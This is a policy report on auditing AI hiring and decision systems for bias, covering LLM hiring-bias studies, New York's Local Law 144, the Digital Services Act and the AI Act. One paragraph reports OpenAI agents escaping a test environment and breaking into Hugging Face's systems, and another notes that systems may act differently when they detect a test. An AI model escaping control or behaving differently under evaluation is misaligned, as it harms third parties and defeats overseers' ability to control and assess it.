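Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so it cannot plausibly explain this result. About 1,000 pairs would have been enough to detect a gap of this size, according to the formula above.

These calculations assume that each pair is independent evidence. An auditor who puts 100 pairs of names on the same 12 CVs has 1,200 pairs but only 12 sets of qualifications, and the result might differ for other CVs. The auditor should also submit some applications twice to measure how often a language model gives different decisions on the same application.

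### The conflicting results of 2024

In the first wave of such tests on language models, some found discrimination against women and minorities, and others found the opposite.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that convert text into lists of numbers. The researchers put 120 first names on more than 500 real CVs and measured how closely the models matched the CVs to more than 500 job descriptions. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, while female names did better than male names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, CVs with Black men's names did worse every time.

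*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 preferred candidates with White names in 50% to 95% of 40 occupations, depending on the model and the set-up. The salaries the models suggested differed by up to 5% between groups. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) cites a Dutch study in which GPT was less likely to offer interviews to people with non-Dutch names.

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to obtain 801 applications for teaching posts in Texas, with CVs and transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each, covering four ethnic groups and both sexes, and had eight models rate them. The models generally gave women moderately higher ratings than men, and gave Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher ratings than White ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern held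 when the researchers changed the instructions or presented the school district as a mostly White one in West Virginia.

Some of the differences an audit finds may be due to chance. Bloomberg reporters had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank eight nearly identical CVs, with names suggesting a man and a woman from each of four ethnic groups, and ran about 1,000 trials per job. For a software engineering job, CVs with Black women's names came first in 11% of trials, compared with the 12.5% expected from a fair ranking. But in about one such test in twelve, a fair system would by chance rank a given group first in 11% of trials or fewer. Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, tested the published figures and found statistically significant differences for two of the four jobs with GPT-3.5 and for none with GPT-4.

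Lerner, who runs a company that sells interview practice, makes a sound criticism of the software engineering result. But the headline that ChatGPT "isn't racist" goes too far, because the data still show bias for two jobs and Lerner concedes that a larger test might reveal more.

### Tests since 2025

Some later tests used far more CVs. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) describes a study by An and colleagues in which five models scored about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. For GPT-3.5 the differences were under half a point, but even small differences matter when many applicants are close to a cut-off. If an employer interviewed everyone with at least 80 points, the chance of an interview would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women and 1.4 percentage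 points lower for Black men than for White men.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings. They showed each model one candidate at a time and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, released from 2024 onwards, none significantly favoured White names and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points. Most newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected when trying to remove bias and then moved closer to neutral, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which showed no significant gap. This is plausible, but they did not test the training itself.

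Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and the models gave ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black applicants rated one at a time scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to remain significant after the correction.

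Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check that their test could have detected a difference. The analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Their results therefore rule out large effects of names in these tests, but not small ones.

For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. When given the whole profile, every model gave men a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, the difference between the White male and White female versions was 899 dollars.

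### Why the results differ

Newer models do behave differently from older ones, but that cannot explain all the disagreement, because different tests of GPT-3.5 gave opposite results:

| Test | What GPT-3.5 had to produce | Sex it favoured | Effect of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | A rating from 1 to 5 for real teaching applicants | Women | Higher ratings for minorities |
| An and colleagues | A score from 0 to 100 for invented CVs | Women | Lower scores for Black men than White men |
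| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone interview | Men, by 1.92 points | More callbacks for White names |
| Keita and colleagues | An estimated salary | Men | Less consistent than the effect of sex |

The test results may differ partly because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5. The tests also measured different things. A model could associate women with good references and men with high pay, so it could rate women higher while suggesting lower pay for them. An employer should test the output it will use.

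The choice of gender signal also matters, because a test that changes names and wording together cannot show which of them affected the model's output. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of each CV that differed in names, titles and pronouns, and in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate these effects, they swapped the descriptive words between men and women on 300 CVs and tested four models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The masculine wording raised the salary in all eight cases. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but for only one acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap.

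The choice of names can reverse an audit's result. Wilson and Caliskan found that either Black or White names could be favored in most tests, depending on how they matched the names for frequency in ordinary text. Shortening the CVs, which makes the name a larger share of the text, increased the number of biased results by 22.2%.

Results also depend on the job and how it is described. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that inclusive wording in an advertisement led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led models to penalise them. The direction of bias can also depend on the cut-off for counting a rating as a success. With the real Texas applications, GPT-3.5 gave its top rating more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to White ones. When Gaebler and colleagues also counted the second-highest rating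 as a success, White applicants did better.

An employer can't conclude much from a published test of the model inside its hiring software, because the provider may have added its own instructions and the employer has its own job advertisements and cut-off. The test needs to use the same model, instructions, advertisements and cut-off as the employer, and someone should repeat it when any of these changes.

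### Money, scope and realism

An audit firm that gives the employer a bad report may lose the next contract. The employer can also ask several firms how they would run the audit and choose the most lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. It also proposes standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the industry. These measures would help, but the conflict of interest remains as long as the company chooses and pays the firm. A stronger remedy would be for a regulator to appoint the auditors and pay them from a fund that companies pay into. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on alternative payment models.

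A narrow scope can make even an honest audit useless. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. That investigation was about security, but an auditor working under the same conditions could easily miss discrimination.

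An audit's scope can also leave out part of the process. Some employers use one language model to summarise CVs and another to judge the summaries. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that candidates' names subtly changed how models framed the summaries and made later hiring judgements less stable. An audit that only tests the second model, by giving it the same summary under different names, would not detect this.

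Many tests also differ from real use. Karvonen and Marks found little bias in models under simple tests. Large biases appeared only when the researchers added details of a real company, even though every prompt warned against discrimination. An auditor who used only the simple tests would have passed every model. Systems may also behave differently when they can detect a test. Auditors should therefore make test cases resemble real ones and compare the results with records of actual decisions.

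Accreditation could at least ensure that auditors know how to run such tests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* contrasts AI with American aviation, where outside auditors must complete specified training. An accreditation body could require AI auditors to know statistics and equality law, and bar those who approve systems they have barely tested. But it would first need standards for a good audit. If those standards required only a few calculations, narrow audits would receive official approval.

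Researchers who test systems without permission need a different kind of protection, because a provider can forbid automated testing in its terms of use and threaten to sue anyone who does it. The law could protect those who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. For deeper access, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the provider's machines without being able to copy the model, or having them work in a secure room. These arrangements largely address the fear of leaks, though providers would still have to trust auditors with some confidential information. If a provider refuses even that, Goyal and colleagues suggest negotiating for more queries in exchange for less access. This would work for measuring selection rates but not for detecting faked answers.

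Public reports would make it harder to hide a bad audit. If an employer can commission three audits and publish only the best, the published one is weak evidence. Registering each audit before it starts would solve this by showing outsiders which reports never appeared. Providers have a legitimate interest in keeping source code and security weaknesses out of these reports, but much less reason to withhold the number of people tested in each group, the auditor's level of access or the faults they have not yet corrected.

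## What happened when audits became compulsory

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, also makes employers publish a summary of each audit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo a broader audit every year. Under both laws the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so they offer some evidence of how far requiring audits and publishing the results can make up for that weakness.

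### What New York's law requires

New York City's AI hiring law covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The company that sells the tool has no duties under the law. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) attribute this partly to the city having power over local employers but not over software companies based elsewhere.

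The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, but not by age or disability. If the tool scores people without selecting anyone, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

This rate can hide a large disparity. Suppose software scores 500 men and 500 women, and 250 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, 70 men and 30 women, the interview rates are 14% and 6%, a ratio of 0.43. The employer would have to publish the 1.0 but not the 0.43.

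The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. DLA Piper describes a right to "opt out" by asking for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer can refuse unless another law requires an alternative, for example because of a disability. For most people, opting out means not applying for the job.

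Penalties range from 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation per day. The law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement. If an unpublished audit counts as one continuing violation, the fine cannot exceed 547,500 dollars a year.

The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects Black applicants at half the rate of White applicants can publish the ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The city relied on applicants to avoid such employers and on employers to worry about their reputations. But other discrimination laws still apply, which gives employers a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio of 0.5 is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue, and losing a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for not publishing.

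### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Two supermarket chains might use the same hiring software. If the first gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and experience and an interview 30% each, the law applies. If the second gives the score 33%, experience 34% and the interview 33%, it does not. The software could be equally biased at both chains, but only the first would have to have it audited. Nobody outside the companies can see the weights.

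For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. The interviews are better evidence of how auditors saw the law than of how many employers it covered. Some firms that had published audits declined to take part.

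Wright and colleagues examined whether job seekers could find audit reports and notices to candidates on employers' websites. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit report and 12 had published a notice.

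The study cannot show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a covered tool, might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is exempt, or might have received a bad result and hidden it. The students did not submit applications, so they would also have missed notices sent only to applicants. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others were required to. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

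Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. That may have protected some New Yorkers from a biased tool, but it left no audit to count. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was exempt.

In a longer search for *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. This was more than the earlier search had found, but there were still audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report put the share using applicant-tracking software at over 98%. Such software often includes automated screening but does not always fall under the law, so the gap suggests that the law is narrow or widely evaded, but does not show which.

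### What the published audits contained

Most of the published figures looked good. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that many of the tools on sale, and possibly most, would fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

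This would be expected if employers published mainly good results, though Wright and colleagues could not prove that they did. Some employers may also have commissioned audits only for tools they already believed were fair.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, which seems to contradict the earlier result. Much of the difference could come from what each study counted. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that a report with 30 ratios contained at least one low one would be

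*1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%*

Real ratios in the same report are not independent, and the two studies examined different sets of audits. But the calculation shows how nearly every ratio can pass while half the reports contain a failure. Some of those failures will be due to chance, especially in small groups. All the low ratios appeared when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none when they compared men and women alone.

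Missing data makes the figures still less certain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. For any group,

*selected ÷ (known applicants + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (known applicants + missing)*

Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 225 out of 600, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 100 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

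With this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that it is extreme to assume everyone with missing data belongs to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. In the example, 50 of the 100 would then be women, and the ratio would be 0.82 even if the tool had rejected all of them. The audits therefore do not show that most tools fail, but many of the passes depend on which applicants declined to state their group.

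Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports Wright and colleagues studied, employers left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The city adopted the rule because small samples give unreliable results, but a minimum number of people would have served that purpose better than a percentage. Two percent is only 20 people in an audit of 1,000 applicants, but it is 10,000 in an audit of 500,000, which is more than enough for a useful comparison.

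An audit may include little data on the employer's own applicants. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Four companies' published results for HireVue tools seemed to come from the same underlying analyses.

Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records, and about 16% of the reports did so. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Such scores will usually be similar for every group whatever the real tool does, so nobody can learn anything about the tool from this kind of audit.

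Even a careful auditor may be unable to do much better. Groves and colleagues found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software companies. The employer must commission the audit, but it usually rents the tool and cannot inspect the model or its training data. The software company can inspect both but has no duty to help. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, since the law requires independence but sets few standards for competence.

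Some reports nevertheless came with broad assurances. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by the auditor in which a tool had failed.

### How the city enforced the law

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mainly waited for complaints. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, let alone whether the employer was required to have it audited. By September 2024 the department had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

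In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools in that period. The state auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's public helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

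The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which the city had not fully investigated. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly.

A more serious limitation is that the department chose the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Both reviews therefore examined employers that had already published something, and would have missed any that had ignored the law altogether.

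The department had given its own explanation a few months earlier, when Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when it took on the law. This is a reasonable complaint about how the city set up enforcement, but it does not explain why the department made so little use of the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had agreed to help. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department did not consistently consult the office even when deciding whether a tool was covered by the law.

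The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where needed. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found. It argued that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it is unlikely to find such evidence while it mostly waits for complaints.

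Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the city's refusals is specific. It also raises the question of whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no such power, but the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city does not need to amend the law before looking for employers that have published nothing.

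Since then the department has gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, reported an authorised staff of 561 in May, the highest in its history, though only 409 posts were filled. He listed cases over delivery workers' pay, shift scheduling and hidden fees, but none under the hiring law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under that law when they wrote their paper.

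There are some signs of change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division and names algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The council has also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The extra capacity matters, but the department also needs it for work on pricing and subscriptions, and has so far given the hiring law little of its attention.

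### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates them based on their user numbers, so a platform cannot avoid the duties by describing its software differently, though it can challenge its designation in court.

Article 34 of the Act requires each platform to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year. These include harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child. The platform must consider how its recommendation, moderation and advertising systems contribute to these risks. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks whether the platform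 has met these and other duties.

The auditor therefore examines rights mostly through the platform's own risk assessment. If an advertising system shows engineering jobs mainly to men, the platform should identify this as a risk to equality and deal with it, and the auditor should judge whether it did both properly. If the platform never compared how often men and women saw the advertisements, a good auditor would report the omission. But unlike New York's law, the Act does not prescribe a calculation, so the public might still not learn the size of the gap.

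Words such as "reasonable" and "effective" give an auditor little to measure. The Commission's rules for these audits require the platform to tell the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform's benchmark for answering complaints promptly is 30 days, the auditor can check the dates, but someone still has to decide whether 30 days is prompt. An auditor who accepts the benchmark without question lets the company choose the standard it is judged by, which was also the main weakness of the internal audits that Raji and colleagues proposed.

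The Act has stricter rules on independence than New York's law. An audit firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The platform must give the firm access to relevant data and premises.

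The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. In either of the last two cases, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out or why it refuses. The platform then publishes the audit, the risk assessment and its response, but may remove confidential information. The first reports came out in November 2024.

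The Commission can act without waiting for an audit, and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In July 2025, after using mystery shoppers, it reached a preliminary finding that the shopping platform Temu had assessed the risk of illegal products using general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros over misleading account verification, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The X investigation opened in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits appeared, so the audits cannot have prompted it. Neither the Temu case nor the X case concerned discrimination.

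### Which design choices mattered

| | New York's hiring law | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether it applies | In practice, the employer | The European Commission |
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with many duties, including the risk assessment |
| Standard | A set formula with no pass mark | Broad duties and a formal opinion |
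| Independence | No financial stake in the employer or the tool's success | Limits on other services, length of appointment and fees |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | The audit, risk assessment and response, with deletions |
| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide turnover |

New York's biggest mistake was probably to let employers decide in private whether the law covered them. As a result, researchers could not calculate how many employers broke the law, and companies with bad results could easily decide they were exempt. The Commission avoids this problem by designating services itself, but it has only a few dozen to designate. New York could not inspect every employer's hiring process, but it could require any employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to file a short declaration, with its reasons if it considers the tool exempt.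 The department could then check a sample.

Audits also need to be published in a central register. New York employers posted them in different parts of their websites, and some replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all on one public page. Employers would then find it much harder to withdraw a report quietly, although the register would still lack any audit they never submitted.

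Whether New York should add a pass mark is less clear. A threshold of 0.8 would attach a consequence to the published figures, but it would also give employers and auditors even more reason to choose data that met the threshold. The European approach, in which the company must respond publicly to the auditor's recommendations, seems better suited to hiring. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 might have a good explanation or might have to change the tool, and applicants could read its response in either case. New York could also keep its standard calculation, which makes it easier for applicants to compare employers.

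Connecticut has dropped the audit and instead gives employers an incentive to test their tools. Its 2026 law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people when an automated tool plays a substantial part in a decision about them. Cunningham and Witt note that courts may take account of an employer's anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. Employers do not have to publish bad test results.

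## Monitoring, complaints and remedies after deployment

A yearly audit can be out of date within weeks if the mix of applicants changes, even if the software stays the same. Suppose an employer's software selects 28% of men, 30% of women without a career break and 10% of women with one. At launch, one in five women who apply has had a break, so the software selects 26% of women and the impact ratio (the women's rate divided by the men's) is 0.93. The employer then advertises part-time posts, and half the women who apply have had a break. The software now selects 20% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.71.

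An update can have the same effect immediately. A provider that retrains a model to improve its average accuracy may make it less accurate for a small group. Staff can also change how they use scores. For example, investigators who once read every file may start closing low-scoring ones unread.

Feedback loops are hard to notice because the records seem to confirm the system's choices. Suppose 10% of claims are fraudulent in each of two neighbourhoods, but a benefits office makes 60 of its 100 visits in the first and 40 in the second. It finds six cases of fraud in the first and four in the second. If it divides the next 100 visits in proportion to recorded fraud, it will split them 60 to 40 again, and the imbalance will persist. If it makes every visit in the neighbourhood with more recorded fraud, the second will disappear from new data. Recital 155 of the EU AI Act cites systems that continue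 to learn after deployment as a particular reason for monitoring.

### What to log and when to act

The housing office should log the version of the score used for each file, the data it used, the result, the investigator's view before seeing the result, the final decision and any complaint. Without the version number, nobody could tell whether a gap between groups began with an update. With these records, the office can track each group's selection rate and false positive rate, and how often complaints from each group succeed. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is a short time given that a discrimination case may take years.

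Some events should suspend the score without any statistics, such as an untested new version or a family losing its rent money because of a high score alone. A gap between groups needs more care because small gaps come and go by chance. If the office runs an independent test each month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

*1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%*

An office that investigates a false alarm every other year may start ignoring real ones. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 12 and test at about 0.4% each month, which brings the yearly risk of a false alarm back to about 5%. But *z* then has to exceed about 2.87 instead of 1.96, so a moderate disparity could continue all year without triggering an alarm.

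A sequential test accumulates evidence from month to month. In the office's test before launch, 70 of the 196 honest households that the score flagged were of foreign descent, or 36%. Suppose the office decides that 50% would be serious enough to act on. It starts with a value of 1. Each time the score wrongly flags a household of foreign descent, the office multiplies the value by 0.50/0.36, or 1.39. For any other household wrongly flagged, it multiplies by 0.50/0.64, or 0.78. If the true share is still 36%, the average multiplier is

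*0.36 × 1.39 + 0.64 × 0.78 ≈ 1*

Under Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, the value then has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the office checks it. If the share has risen to 50%, the value will typically pass 20 after about 74 wrongful flags, which this office would produce in five or six months. The test would usually miss a rise to 40%, so the office has to decide beforehand how large a change it is willing to miss.

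An alarm is a reason for review but doesn't prove discrimination, since the share could also rise because more households of foreign descent have mismatched income records. The test needs the ethnic origin of only about 14 households a month, but the office would still have to meet the conditions of Article 4a to use that data.

### Duties and powers under the AI Act

The provider has the main duty to monitor. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, it must actively collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Much of that data belongs to deployers. The housing office must also monitor the score. If it has reason to think the score endangers people's rights, it must suspend its use and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council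 dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed high-risk uses begin.

Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a deadline of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death, and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests across several countries. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority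 must inform the public bodies that protect those rights.

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents works better for accidents than for discrimination. Unlike a death, a disparity has no single date. It builds up over thousands of decisions, and a court may take years to settle whether it infringes equality law. A provider that sees an impact ratio fall to 0.71 could argue that it is not yet aware of an infringement. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a reportable incident, but this helps only once someone has established that the approvals were discriminatory. The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025 but published a draft for consultation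 on 26 September.

Anyone, including a charity with no personal stake, can complain to a market surveillance authority if they believe someone has broken the EU AI Act. *Article 85*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the authority to take complaints "into account" in its work, but gives the complainant no stated right to a decision. The GDPR is stronger here, because people can go to court if a data protection authority ignores their complaint for three months.

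Several bodies can order changes to a system, with different limits:

| Body | What it can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Correction, withdrawal or recall of a system | Must first evaluate the system |
| AI Office | The same, for systems it supervises, with fines | Covers only certain systems |
| Data protection authority | Changes to data processing, or a ban on it | Needs a breach of data protection law |
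| Court | Compensation and, depending on national law, an order to stop | Somebody has to bring a case |
| Equality body | Depends on national law | Often only recommendations |

If a market surveillance authority finds that a system breaks the EU AI Act, Article 79 lets it give the operator up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw the system. If the operator fails to act, the authority can ban the system from the national market. Article 82 also lets the authority require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. This could be the most useful power against discrimination, because a provider can complete all the required documents and still sell a system that discriminates.

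The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It doesn't supervise systems used for law enforcement, border control or justice, or some systems used in finance. Articles 75a to 75c, which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026, let it enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to give access to its system. It can also make a company's promises legally binding and fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day. When a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach, it has four months to say whether it will act.

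Equality bodies gained less from the amendments. Under Article 77, they now request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This spares a small equality body from negotiating with a software company, but a slow authority can hold up its case. While the change was still a proposal, Ireland's equality body, IHREC, objected in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* that the amendments were going ahead without an adequate impact assessment. Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, but Article 77 gives them no new powers to enforce equality law. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that those powers have to come from national legislation.

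### One complaint, from suspicion to remedy

Suppose a tenant of foreign descent receives her third letter in a year saying that a score put her file at the front of the queue for investigation. Investigators found nothing wrong the first two times. Most people in her position would not know about the score. From December 2027, the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Until then, many people will learn of an algorithm only if they request their data under the GDPR or a journalist writes about it.

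She asks the office for an explanation and learns that her irregular earnings raised her score. The explanation may be accurate, but it doesn't show how the score treats other people. She takes the letters to a tenants' group, where 31 of the 50 members who received one are of foreign descent, compared with a quarter of the office's tenants. These figures prove little, because people who feel unfairly treated are more likely to come forward, but they are a good reason to ask for better data.

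The group complains to the equality body and the market surveillance authority. The equality body obtains the impact assessment and the office's monitoring records through the authority. They show that households of foreign descent made up 36% of wrongful flags before launch and have made up 50% since an update in the spring.

Under the EU's equality directives, the burden of proof can shift to the defendant. If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. The Court of Justice applied this idea to an opaque pay system in a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss. It held that if nobody can understand how a pay system works and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The same reasoning should apply to a score that the office using it cannot explain. In 2012 the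 Court ruled that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the file on the successful candidate, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count towards the presumption of discrimination.

The office argues that the update catches more fraud. The equality body points out that the previous version caught almost as much with a smaller disparity, and the office has no good answer. A court awards the tenant compensation. She would probably take no further action, since her own case is over, but the market surveillance authority also orders the provider to correct the score. The office returns to the previous version and rereads the files of everyone the new one wrongly flagged.

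Few real complaints would go this smoothly. In some countries, the equality body can only advise the tenant or give an opinion, while in others it can make a binding decision or bring a case itself. Two EU directives adopted in 2024 set minimum standards for these bodies, including adequate resources and powers to investigate and take part in court cases. Member states had to apply them by June 2026.

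### Mobley v. Workday

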